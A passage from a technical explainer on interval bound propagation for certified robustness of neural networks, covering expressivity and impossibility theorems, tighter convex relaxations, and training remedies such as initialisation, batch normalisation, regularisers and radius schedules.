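On the example's own box, every inner ReLU outputs 0 and IBP returns exactly 1. Any box from the other class is at least $g$ away in some coordinate, where $g$ is the smallest gap between boxes of different classes, so one inner ReLU is at least $g$ on that whole box. With $K = 1/g$, the expression in brackets can't be positive, and IBP returns exactly 0.

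The IBP bounds of the network $\sum_i y_i \varphi_i(x)$, with labels $y_i = \pm 1$, therefore have the correct sign on every training box and are at least 1 away from zero. Overlapping boxes of the same class only move the output further from zero. The network has two hidden layers and $2m + 1$ ReLUs per example, or about 94 million ReLUs for the 60,000 training images of MNIST.

This proves that a certifiable network exists for the training set, but that network would be useless in practice because it memorises the training boxes and outputs zero almost everywhere else. The result therefore doesn't show how much certified accuracy is possible on new images.

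### Finding such networks is hard in general

Every network has an interval-friendly version up to a small error, but Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can construct this version from the original for all networks. They studied the problem of computing a network's output range up to an error $\delta$ at each end, where the network has $m$ inputs between 0 and 1 and an output between 0 and 1. For $\delta \ge 1/2$ the problem is trivial, because the single value 1/2 is always an acceptable answer. For any smaller $\delta$ it is both NP-hard and coNP-hard.

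Their proof, like Sälzer and Lange's, turns a logical formula into a network. If some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, the network's maximum exceeds $1/2 + \delta$. Otherwise the maximum is at most $1/2 - \delta$. Even a rough estimate of the network's range is therefore enough to decide whether the formula can be satisfied.

If an efficient method could convert any network into one with nearly exact interval bounds, a single IBP pass through the converted network would estimate the range and so solve the formula. Any other fast and precise analysis would also solve it, so the difficulty isn't specific to intervals.

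This is again a worst-case result, and it involves a box that fills the entire input space, whereas certified training uses only small boxes around data points. Gradient descent may still find certifiable networks for image data.

### Alternating points and one hidden layer

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) open *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* with a network that handles three intervals robustly: −3 to −1, −1 to 1 and 1 to 3. For all three, IBP returns the output interval −1 to 1, so it can't determine the sign on any of them. A failure on one network proves little, as networks $A$ and $B$ show, so they looked for tasks for which IBP can't certify any network.

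Their first such task places points on a line at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels that alternate between −1 and 1. Let the perturbation radius $\alpha$ be at most 1. According to their theorem, no ReLU network with one hidden layer can classify $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more of these points in a way that IBP certifies at radius $\alpha$, where $\lceil \cdot \rceil$ means rounding up. For $\alpha = 0.5$, this rules out certifying 9 or more points. Mirman, Baader and Vechev also construct a one-hidden-layer network, with three ReLUs per point, that is robust at every point but that IBP can't certify.

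The theorem also requires the network to output exactly the label, −1 or 1, at each point. A shortened argument, which differs from the published proof, shows where this requirement matters. A one-hidden-layer network with one input is a sum of hinges $M\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Nx + b)$ plus a constant. Each hinge is flat on one side of its kink and has a slope of size $|MN|$ on the other.

1. Take a point with label 1. Every hinge with negative $M$ that is on at this point lowers the IBP lower bound by $\alpha|MN|$, because IBP evaluates it at the worse end of the box. As the output at the point is 1, IBP can certify the point only if these slopes add up to less than $1/\alpha$.
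2. Between two negative neighbours, the function has to rise by 2 and then fall by 2, each over a distance of 2. Its slope therefore drops from at least 1 to at most −1. Only hinges with negative $M$ can lower the slope, so their sizes must add up to at least 2 around each such point.
3. A hinge that opens to the right is still on at the rightmost positive point, and one that opens to the left is still on at the leftmost. With $p$ positive points, the two outermost ones together carry slopes of at least $2(p - 2)$, but they can tolerate less than $2/\alpha$.

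It follows that $p < 2 + 1/\alpha$, and the same limit holds for the negative points. For $\alpha = 0.5$ there can be at most three of each, or six in total, so this argument rules out seven points, fewer than the nine in the theorem.

### Does the limit survive if outputs may grow?

Certification needs only the right sign, so the requirement of outputs of exactly −1 or 1 deserves a test. The following check is an independent calculation and doesn't come from the paper. Consider a one-hidden-layer network whose weights grow by a factor of 5 from hinge to hinge:

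$$f(x) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2.5) - 25\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 4.5) + \dots - 390{,}625\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 16.5).$$

It has nine hinges, one for each of the points from 2 to 18. The first hinge turns on at 0.5, before the first box begins. Each later hinge turns on at the right edge of one box and reverses the output's sign before the next box begins. The outputs grow from point to point by a factor that soon settles near 5. The table gives the IBP bounds at radius 0.5 for the first five points and the last one.

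| Point | Label | Output at the point | IBP interval at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 to −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 to 7 |
| 6 | −1 | −25.5 | −41 to −10 |
| 8 | 1 | 120 | 42 to 198 |
| 10 | −1 | −609.5 | −1,000 to −219 |
| 18 | −1 | −379,777.5 | −623,918 to −135,637 |

Every interval in the table has the right sign, and so do the intervals for the three points left out of it. IBP therefore certifies all nine points, and the theorem does not apply to this network.

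The pattern continues for any number of points. If the newest hinge has weight $w$, it moves the bound at least $w$ in the right direction. The hinge before it reverses at most $0.8w$ of that, the one before that adds at least $0.2w$, and the remaining effects alternate and shrink. At a general radius $\alpha < 1$, any growth factor above $2/(1 - \alpha)$ works. The paper's abstract omits the condition on the outputs, but the claim is false without it.

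With this escape, the largest weight grows exponentially with the number of points. Adding a second hidden layer is a much better remedy. The bumps from the training-set construction, with $K = 1$, handle the same nine points with 27 ReLUs and outputs of exactly −1 and 1, and IBP computes those outputs without error. The theorem is therefore best read as a limit on shallow networks whose outputs stay similar in size. It doesn't apply to the deep networks that certified training normally uses.

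### Three points that no network can certify completely

The second impossibility result holds for ReLU networks of any depth. It needs only three points: −2 and 2 with label −1, and 0 with label 1. The boxes around neighbouring points meet when the radius reaches 1. Mirman, Baader and Vechev call a classifier completely provable if IBP certifies all three points at every radius below 1, and they prove that no such network exists.

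Suppose such a network existed. Its output would be positive everywhere between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be exactly 0 at both −1 and 1. The main step of the proof is a theorem that if a network has the same output at both ends of an interval, then the IBP interval for some smaller box strictly inside already contains that output. Here, the IBP interval for some box strictly between −1 and 1 must contain 0. This box fits into a box of some radius below 1 around the middle point. IBP's interval never shrinks when the box grows, so IBP can't certify the middle point at that radius, which contradicts the assumption.

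Mirman, Baader and Vechev prove the theorem about repeated values by induction over the operations that make up a network. The simplest network for this dataset, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, illustrates the theorem. Its true minimum on the box from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ is $1 - \epsilon$, but IBP computes $1 - 2\epsilon$ because it treats both ReLUs as able to equal $\epsilon$ at once. The bound reaches 0 at radius 0.5, although the true minimum stays positive until radius 1.

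Other networks do much better. For any chosen radius $\epsilon < 1$, we can build a bump $\varphi$ for the middle box with $K = 1/(2 - 2\epsilon)$, as in the training-set construction, and use the output $2\varphi(x) - 1$. At that radius, IBP returns exactly 1 for the middle point and −1 for the other two. The factor $K$ is 5 at radius 0.9, 50 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.999. Each of these networks also certifies the points at all smaller radii and fails only at radii between its own and 1. A single network of this form would need an infinite $K$ to certify the points at every radius below 1.

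### Why the results do not contradict each other

In the positive theorem, the builder of the network knows the tolerance $\delta$ in advance. Complete provability instead requires one fixed network to succeed at every radius below the limit. As the radius approaches 1, the smallest correct output on the middle box approaches 0, so it eventually falls below any tolerance chosen beforehand.

| Result | What the network must do | Does one exist? |
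|---|---|---|
| Universal approximation | Have IBP bounds within a chosen $\delta > 0$ of the true range, on every box | Yes |
| Finite training set | Have IBP bounds of the right sign at one fixed radius, on boxes that don't touch across classes | Yes, with two hidden layers |
| Alternating points | Output exactly ±1 at the points and have IBP bounds of the right sign at radius $\alpha$, with one hidden layer | Not for $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ points or more |
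| Three points | Have IBP bounds of the right sign at every radius below half the distance between the points | No |

The three-point theorem is too narrow to explain the gap between certified and standard accuracy, although Mirman, Baader and Vechev present their results as an explanation of it. Certified training fixes $\epsilon$ in advance, and the obstacle disappears at any fixed radius below the limit. The theorem may still point to a real difficulty, because the weights in the example grow without bound as boxes of different classes come closer together.

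The positive results don't explain the gap either. They don't show how large a network has to be to generalise well, or whether gradient descent can find such a network. Wang, Shi and colleagues proved that IBP training converges, but only under restrictive conditions.

### What tighter relaxations can express

Other relaxations might allow exact bounds where intervals allow only approximate ones. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) call an analysis precise if its output bounds equal the true range on every box. They asked which continuous piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute, can be represented by a ReLU network that allows a precise analysis.

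They compared four kinds of relaxation. DeepPoly is mathematically the same as CROWN. The triangle relaxation encloses each ReLU with three lines instead of two, which is the tightest convex description of a single ReLU. Multi-neuron relaxations describe several ReLUs of a layer jointly and so keep some of the dependencies between them. For functions of one variable, the results are:

| Relaxation | Increasing or decreasing functions | Convex functions | All functions |
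|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Yes | No | No |
| DeepPoly | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Multi-neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes, with one hidden layer |

IBP handles increasing functions because a sum of steps can represent them, and two nested ReLUs make a step with exact interval bounds. It fails even on $|x|$, which takes the same value at 1 and −1, for the same reason it fails on the three points.

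Tighter relaxations are also exact for more of the networks that represent a given function. A convex function made of $n$ straight pieces has $n - 1$ kinks, and a one-hidden-layer network can represent each kink with a ReLU that opens to the left or to the right. The triangle relaxation is exact for all $2^{n-1}$ choices, while the version of DeepPoly that always uses zero as its lower line is exact for only one network of a similar form. Baader, Müller and colleagues suggest that this wider choice could help training, if researchers can solve the optimisation problems that tighter relaxations cause.

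With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on the maximum of two numbers. The obvious network computes $\max(x, y) = y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, then $x - y$ lies between −1 and 1, and the upper line of the triangle gives

$$\max(x, y) \;\le\; y + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - y + 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x + y + 1).$$

At $x = y = 1$ this bound equals 1.5, while the true maximum is 1 and IBP's upper bound is 2. Adding layers does not make the bounds exact. Baader, Müller and colleagues choose a neighbourhood of a point where $x = y$ that is small enough that every ReLU in it either never switches or switches exactly on the line $x = y$. In that neighbourhood, they can replace the whole network with a single-layer one whose triangle bounds are at least as tight. This simpler network has the form above, and its bounds are not exact.

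This failure is surprising because the exact range is easy to compute. The maximum increases in both inputs, so its range follows from its values at two corners of the box. The failure arises only when the bounds must be exact. By the universal approximation theorem, some network approximates the maximum with interval bounds within any chosen $\delta > 0$ of the true range, and certification can tolerate such an error when the margin is positive.

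Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that multi-neuron relaxations do not remove the limit for a given network, even if the relaxation describes each whole layer as tightly as a convex set can. In their example, the first layer's outputs $(u_1, u_2)$ can reach $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ but never the midpoint $(1, 1)$, which any convex set containing the first two points must also contain. The rest of the network computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, which is at least 1 for all outputs that the first layer can produce but 0 at the midpoint, so the relaxation's lower bound is at most 0. Mao, Zhang and Vechev also prove that such errors can be arbitrarily large, and that describing any fixed number of neighbouring layers jointly doesn't remove them.

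The answer changes if we can replace a network with another that computes the same function. For every continuous piecewise linear function, with any number of inputs, there is a ReLU network that computes it and that a layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly. Mao, Zhang and Vechev construct this network by adding a polynomial number of ReLU neurons to an existing one without altering its function. No single-neuron relaxation can give exact bounds for every such function, and the maximum function is a counterexample. They propose training methods designed for multi-neuron relaxations, although these relaxations take much more computation to solve than single-neuron ones.

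## Why do interval bounds explode or neurons die at the start of training?

Interval bounds are nearly useless at the random weights where training starts. Each layer multiplies the width of the intervals, until the bounds on the logits are thousands of times wider than the logits. The gradient of the IBP loss then mostly switches neurons off instead of training them to distinguish the classes. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021), Shi, Wang and colleagues attributed IBP's long training schedules to exploding bounds and a surplus of inactive neurons, and proposed remedies for both.

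### How much each layer widens the intervals

Suppose a layer has $n$ inputs, zero biases, and weights drawn independently from a distribution symmetric around zero. Under the IBP rule for affine layers, the width of a neuron's interval is the sum of the input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If the input widths average $\delta$, the expected output width is $n\,\mathbb{E}|w|\,\delta$. For Gaussian weights with standard deviation $\sigma$, $\mathbb{E}|w|$ is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$.

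ReLU then halves the expected width. To see why, let the interval before ReLU have centre $c$ and width $D$. Because the weights are symmetric, the centre $-c$ is just as likely. After ReLU, the widths of these two intervals add up to

$$\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(c + \tfrac{D}{2}) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - \tfrac{D}{2})\big] + \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(-c + \tfrac{D}{2}) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-c - \tfrac{D}{2})\big] = D,$$

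since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$ for every $z$. Their average is $D/2$. An affine layer followed by ReLU therefore multiplies the expected width by

$$g = \tfrac{1}{2}\, n\, \sigma \sqrt{2/\pi} = \frac{n\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

Shi and colleagues call this factor the difference gain. The usual initialisations make it large. He initialisation, a standard choice for ReLU networks, sets $\sigma = \sqrt{2/n}$ so that ordinary signals keep the same size from layer to layer. This gives $g = \sqrt{n/\pi}$, or 12.8 for a layer with 512 inputs. The uniform version of Xavier initialisation, the default in Shi and colleagues' comparisons, gives $\sqrt{n}/4$, or 5.7 for the same layer.

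The table applies these factors to a network with 512 inputs and five layers of 512 neurons. The radius is 8/255, so each input interval is 0.063 wide.

| Initialisation | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He (Gaussian) | 0.80 | 10.2 | 131 | 1,670 | 21,300 |
| Xavier (uniform) | 0.35 | 2.0 | 11.4 | 64 | 363 |
| Shi and colleagues | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

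Under He initialisation, the intervals widen by a factor of about 339,000, while the neurons' actual values stay around 1 if the inputs do. Little of this width reflects real sensitivity. A random 512 by 512 matrix with He weights increases the distance between two vectors by a factor of at most about $2\sqrt{2}$, and ReLU never increases it. The value of any neuron in the fifth layer can therefore differ by at most about 257 between two inputs from the same box, so the average interval there is at least 80 times too wide.

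Shi and colleagues measured the gain on a seven-layer convolutional network, averaging over 100 random initialisations. For a convolution, $n$ is the number of pixels the kernel covers times the number of input channels, so a 3 by 3 kernel on a colour image has 27 inputs. The network's largest layer is fully connected and has 32,768 inputs.

| Initialisation | $n = 27$ | $n = 576$ | $n = 1{,}152$ | $n = 32{,}768$ |
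|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier (uniform) | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| He (Gaussian) | 2.93 | 13.54 | 19.15 | 102.13 |
| Orthogonal | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |
| Shi and colleagues | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The measured values match the formulas. Shi and colleagues give no formula for orthogonal initialisation, which Gowal and colleagues had used.

### An initialisation that stops the growth

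Solving $g = 1$ for the standard deviation gives Shi and colleagues' initialisation:

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{n}.$$

For a layer with 512 inputs, this standard deviation is 0.0049, compared with 0.0625 under He initialisation. In networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the interval widths double at each addition. Halving the next layer's weights cancels this doubling.

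The smaller weights also shrink the ordinary signals. Each layer multiplies their typical size by $\sigma\sqrt{n/2} = \sqrt{\pi/n}$, which is 0.078 for 512 inputs. After five layers the signals are 339,000 times smaller. He initialisation widened the intervals by the same factor, so the bounds are as loose relative to the signals as before.

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant multiplies all later values and bounds by the same constant. No bound changes sign, so rescaling does not certify any more examples or make any unstable neuron stable. Any benefit must come from its effect on training. Scaling the weights down prevents the loss from starting at an enormous value, and may also help by making the training steps larger relative to the weights. Shi and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, whose first steps move each weight by about the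 learning rate, here 0.0005. That is 10% of a typical weight under their initialisation but less than 1% under He initialisation.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the weaker signals may harm early training, when $\epsilon$ is small and certified training is close to standard training.

### How supporting neurons lose their gradient

Even a network with one hidden layer can fail at the start, although its intervals have no depth in which to explode. The following calculation is independent and doesn't come from a paper, but it uses the two-layer network that Wang and colleagues analysed:

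$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_r \cdot x).$$

The $m$ output weights $a_r$ are randomly 1 or −1 and stay fixed. The hidden weights start as independent Gaussian values with standard deviation 1. The sign of $f$ determines which of two classes the network predicts, so for an image of the positive class, neurons with $a_r = 1$ raise $f$ toward the correct answer and neurons with $a_r = -1$ lower it.

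To bound the margin from below, IBP takes the lowest value of every supporting neuron and the highest value of every opposing one:

$$\text{supporting: } \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x - \epsilon\|w\|_1), \qquad \text{opposing: } \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + \epsilon\|w\|_1),$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the neuron's absolute weights. For MNIST's 784 pixels, this sum is about $784 \times 0.8 \approx 626$. At radius 0.04, the term $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ is therefore about 25, with little variation between neurons. The response $w \cdot x$ is a Gaussian number with mean zero, and its standard deviation is the Euclidean length of the image, which is about 9 for a typical digit.

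A supporting neuron has a positive lower bound only if its response exceeds 25, or 2.8 standard deviations, which happens for about 1 neuron in 370. The other supporting neurons contribute zero to the bound, and because ReLU is flat below zero, they receive no gradient from this image. But 99.7% of the opposing neurons have a positive upper bound and do receive a gradient.

| Radius | $\epsilon\Vert w\Vert_1$ | Supporting neurons with a gradient | Opposing neurons with a gradient | Expected lower bound on the margin, $m = 2{,}000$ |
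|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.005 | 3.1 | 36% | 64% | −70 |
| 0.01 | 6.3 | 24% | 76% | −140 |
| 0.02 | 12.5 | 8% | 92% | −280 |
| 0.04 | 25.0 | 0.3% | 99.7% | −560 |

The last column follows from the halving rule. After ReLU, an interval of width $2\epsilon\|w\|_1$ has an average width of $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, which is the average gap between an opposing and a supporting neuron. With $m/2$ neurons on each side, the expected bound is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon\|w\|_1\sqrt{m}$. Adding neurons therefore makes the bound worse, while the typical size of the margin on the unperturbed image stays at 6.

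When the supporting neurons are inactive, the loss can fall only if the opposing neurons shrink. A gradient step moves an opposing neuron's weights in the direction $-(x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w))$. The $-x$ term lowers the neuron's response to the image, and the $-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ term pulls every weight towards zero.

But every neuron that opposes one class supports the other. Suppose a step of size $\eta$ on an image $x'$ suppresses a neuron that should respond to another image, $x$. The neuron's response to $x$ falls by about $\eta\, x \cdot x'$. The step also shrinks the weights, which narrows the neuron's interval, but this raises its lower bound on $x$ by only $\eta\epsilon^2 d \approx 1.25\eta$, where $d$ is the number of pixels. The remaining terms average to zero. If two digits share even a few bright pixels, $x \cdot x'$ is well above 1.25, so the step usually pushes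 the neuron's lower bound on $x$ further below zero.

If this continues until every neuron's upper bound is negative on every image, the network outputs zero for every input in the boxes. The loss is then $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ per image, far below its initial value of about 560, but the predictions are no better than chance and every gradient is zero. The calculation describes only the first steps and doesn't prove that training always ends in this state. It is consistent with a result of Wang and colleagues, who trained on two MNIST digits with a large fixed radius and ended with errors close to 50%. At a radius of 0.005, over a third of the supporting neurons still receive a gradient, which is one reason to start with a small radius and raise it gradually.

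### Why inactive neurons tighten the bounds

The pressure towards inactive neurons persists after the first steps. ReLU changes an interval of width 2 differently depending on where the interval lies. An interval from 1 to 3 keeps its full width, and one from −1 to 1 shrinks to a width of 1. An interval from −3 to −1 becomes exactly zero, so it passes no uncertainty to the next layer. Training can therefore tighten the bounds by pushing neurons below zero, even if this discards information that the classifier needs.

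Shi and colleagues found the resulting imbalance in CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Without batch normalisation, about 91% of the neurons were inactive and 7% were active. Their plots show more inactive neurons when the radius rises to its target over fewer epochs. They argue that too many inactive neurons reduce the network's capacity and block gradients.

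Their figures don't distinguish useless neurons from selective ones. A neuron counts as inactive on an image if its upper bound there is zero or negative, but it may be active on other images. Sparse activity isn't necessarily harmful, so the argument that the imbalance is harmful depends on whether correcting it also improves accuracy.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation subtracts the batch average from a neuron's input, divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Shi and colleagues compute these statistics from the unperturbed images and apply the same transformation to the interval bounds. Subtracting the average moves the intervals towards zero, so fewer lie entirely below zero. Earlier certified training had used batch normalisation in some layers of some networks, but Shi and colleagues placed it after every convolutional and fully connected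 layer except the classification layer.

To see which part of the operation helps, they trained CNN-7 with the subtraction alone, the division alone, both, or neither. They computed all certified accuracies from interval bounds.

| Subtract average | Divide by deviation | Active neurons | Inactive neurons | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 7.4% | 90.6% | 42.64% | 30.09% |
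| Yes | No | 13.5% | 84.7% | 44.64% | 31.93% |
| No | Yes | 16.9% | 80.4% | 45.59% | 32.22% |
| Yes | Yes | 21.3% | 75.9% | 48.28% | 34.42% |

In every row, accuracy rises with the share of active neurons. That supports the diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because batch normalisation also makes ordinary networks easier to train. The division raises the active share more than the subtraction does, although only the subtraction centres the intervals. Shi and colleagues suspect that the division makes optimisation easier in general, so training relies less on switching neurons off. Even in the best network, three quarters of the neurons remain inactive.

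Batch normalisation complicates the case for the new initialisation. If a layer's weights shrink by some factor, the average and standard deviation of its outputs shrink by the same factor, so the normalised output stays the same. At the start of training, the scale of the weights therefore matters only in the classification layer, which has no normalisation after it. Shi and colleagues still found tighter bounds early in training. In the first epoch, the logarithm of the ratio between the last layer's width and the input width was 11.56 with their initialisation and 16.29 without it. If these are natural logarithms, the bounds were over 100 times tighter. A few epochs later the values were 11.24 and 11.90, so most of the advantage had disappeared.

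### Two regularisers

Since the initialisation controls the bounds only at the start, Shi and colleagues add two penalties to the loss while $\epsilon$ rises. One penalises wide intervals:

$$L_{\text{tightness}} = \frac{1}{\tau m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\tau - \frac{\Delta_0}{\Delta_i}\Big).$$

Here $m$ is the number of hidden layers, $\Delta_i$ is the average interval width in layer $i$ before its activation, and $\Delta_0$ is the width at the input. With the tolerance $\tau$ set to 0.5, the penalty starts when a layer's intervals are more than twice as wide as the input's.

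The form of this penalty may explain why it works better with the new initialisation. When $\Delta_i$ is 10,000 times $\Delta_0$, halving $\Delta_i$ raises the ratio $\Delta_0/\Delta_i$ only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so the penalty barely changes and does little to guide training. But when $\Delta_i$ is 4 times $\Delta_0$, halving it removes the layer's penalty.

The other regulariser balances active and inactive neurons. Let $c_j$ be the centre of neuron $j$'s interval before ReLU. For each layer, Shi and colleagues compute

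$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{\text{active}} c_j}{-\sum_{\text{inactive}} c_j}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_{\text{active}} (c_j - \bar{c})^2}{\sum_{\text{inactive}} (c_j - \bar{c})^2},$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average centre in the layer. The penalty is zero while both ratios lie between 0.5 and 2, and grows as they leave this range. It compares the contributions of the two groups rather than their numbers, so a few strongly active neurons can balance many weakly inactive ones.

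The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{IBP}} + \lambda_0 \Big(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon_{\text{target}}}\Big)\big(L_{\text{tightness}} + L_{\text{ReLU}}\big),$$

where $L_{\text{ReLU}}$ is the balancing penalty. Both penalties fade to zero as $\epsilon$ reaches its target, and the rest of the training uses the IBP loss alone. Shi and colleagues used $\lambda_0 = 0.5$ on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Values from 0.1 to 2 changed certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 only between 33.09% and 34.58%.

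### Results with a shorter schedule

Shi and colleagues trained for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10, with one epoch on the clean loss, 80 with a rising radius and 79 at the full radius. Earlier results took 2,000 or 3,200 epochs. The next table compares three methods on CNN-7 under equal schedules, with clean accuracy in brackets. All three use batch normalisation in every layer, and CROWN-IBP also uses loss fusion. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

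| Dataset and radius | Epochs | Plain IBP | CROWN-IBP | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 70 | 87.97% (97.41%) | 87.96% (97.25%) | 88.97% (97.67%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70 | 30.12% (41.28%) | 28.71% (36.81%) | 31.19% (43.36%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 160 | 32.99% (46.20%) | 30.33% (41.24%) | 34.42% (48.28%) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 80 | 17.16% (25.32%) | 16.65% (23.73%) | 17.64% (25.71%) |

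The gains are consistent but small. On CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues average 34.42% over five runs, with a best run of 34.97%. The best earlier result they list for a conventional network is 33.38%, from 2,000 epochs of CROWN-IBP. Much of the progress came from a change to the architecture, since plain IBP with full batch normalisation already reached 32.99% in 160 epochs, more than the 31.56% that Gowal and colleagues reached with interval bounds after 3,200.

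The method also did better than plain IBP and standard CROWN-IBP at other radii. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it certified 52.85% of the test images, compared with 51.25% for plain IBP. But a version of CROWN-IBP that keeps its linear relaxation throughout training certified 56.39% at that radius.

The saving in time is much larger than the gain in accuracy. Shi and colleagues estimate that the 160-epoch run takes 9,512 seconds on one graphics processor. Plain IBP takes 8,748 seconds on the same schedule, so the regularisers add about 9%. The 2,000-epoch CROWN-IBP run took 52,362 seconds on each of four processors, about 22 times the processor time of the 160-epoch run with the regularisers.

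### Which change matters most?

Shi and colleagues added the components one by one, again using CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table gives average certified accuracy over five runs.

| Batch normalisation | Initialisation | Regularisers | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Xavier | None | 29.82% | 30.57% |
| Convolutions only | Xavier | None | 28.88% | 30.79% |
| Every layer | Xavier | None | 30.12% | 32.99% |
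| Every layer | New | None | 30.40% | 32.37% |
| Every layer | New | Tightness | 31.04% | 33.26% |
| Every layer | New | Balance | 30.62% | 33.54% |
| Every layer | Xavier | Both | 30.71% | 33.66% |
| Every layer | New | Both | 31.19% | 34.42% |

In the longer schedule, batch normalisation accounts for 2.4 of the 3.9 points gained. Nearly all of that comes from normalising the single hidden fully connected layer, which earlier networks had left unnormalised. That layer has 32,768 inputs and the largest difference gain.

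The new initialisation doesn't clearly help by itself. Without regularisers, it lowers certified accuracy by 0.6 points in the longer schedule and raises it by 0.3 in the shorter one, but the standard deviations between runs are about 0.3 points. With both regularisers, it adds 0.8 points in the longer schedule. Shi and colleagues found it more useful on a deeper network trained on Tiny ImageNet, where the bounds explode more severely, especially in the early epochs.

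The regularisers in turn depend on batch normalisation. Without it, training can satisfy the tightness penalty by shrinking all the network's outputs, which narrows the intervals but leaves them just as wide relative to the outputs.

A test on CROWN-IBP suggests that some of these problems are specific to interval bounds. For CROWN-IBP without loss fusion, adding full batch normalisation raised certified accuracy from 31.98% to 33.07%, but the initialisation and regularisers then made no significant difference. Shi and colleagues note that CROWN-IBP starts with tighter bounds and that its relaxation is exact for active neurons as well as inactive ones. Switching neurons off therefore brings less benefit during training, and about 19% of the neurons were active even without the regularisers.

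Later work has kept most of this recipe. According to Kaulen and colleagues, all recent work uses the initialisation, all state-of-the-art methods use the regularisation, and CNN-7 with full batch normalisation is the standard test network. There is less support for the short schedule. When Kaulen and colleagues retuned IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reached 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy, compared with 48.94% and 34.97% for Shi and colleagues' best run. Their better settings gave more weight to the clean loss, often with longer warm-up and ramp-up phases. The comparison isn't equal, because Kaulen and colleagues trained for 260 epochs, used a complete verifier with a time limit and chose their settings on the test set. Still, almost all of the improvement is in clean accuracy, which suggests that the shorter schedule had reduced clean accuracy more than certified accuracy.

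## Why must the perturbation radius be raised gradually?

IBP training that starts at the full radius can produce a network that predicts the same class for every input. The MNIST networks that Gowal and colleagues trained this way reached at most 11.35% accuracy. A network that always predicts "one" would score exactly that, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test images are ones. Nearly all IBP training therefore starts at radius zero and raises the radius over thousands of steps.

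### The schedule

The standard schedule has three phases:

1. **Warm-up.** Train on the clean loss for $W$ steps.
2. **Ramp-up.** Over the next $R$ steps, raise $\epsilon$ in a straight line from 0 to the training radius. Over the same steps, move $\kappa$, the weight of the clean loss, from $\kappa_{\text{start}}$ to $\kappa_{\text{end}}$.
3. **Full radius.** Keep $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$ fixed for the remaining steps and lower the learning rate.

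If $p$ is the completed fraction of the ramp-up, the settings at any step are

$$\epsilon = p\,\epsilon_{\text{train}}, \qquad \kappa = \kappa_{\text{start}} + p\,(\kappa_{\text{end}} - \kappa_{\text{start}}).$$

Gowal and colleagues set $\kappa_{\text{start}}$ to 1 and tried both 0 and 0.5 for $\kappa_{\text{end}}$. They spent the following numbers of steps on each phase:

| Dataset | Warm-up | Ramp-up | Full radius |
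|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,000 | 10,000 | 48,000 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 5,000 | 50,000 | 45,000 |
| ImageNet, reduced | 10,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 |

On every dataset, the learning rate dropped only after the ramp-up had ended, so the optimiser could still take large steps while the radius was changing.

### Why a large radius leads to constant predictions

Training can lower a high IBP loss by tightening the bounds, which requires many weights to change together. It can also simply shrink the outputs. To see when shrinking pays, multiply the last layer's weights by a factor $s$ and ignore its biases. Every lower limit $\underline{m}_j$ on a logit difference then changes by the same factor, and the IBP loss becomes

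$$L(s) = \text{average of } \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-s\,\underline{m}_j}\Big).$$

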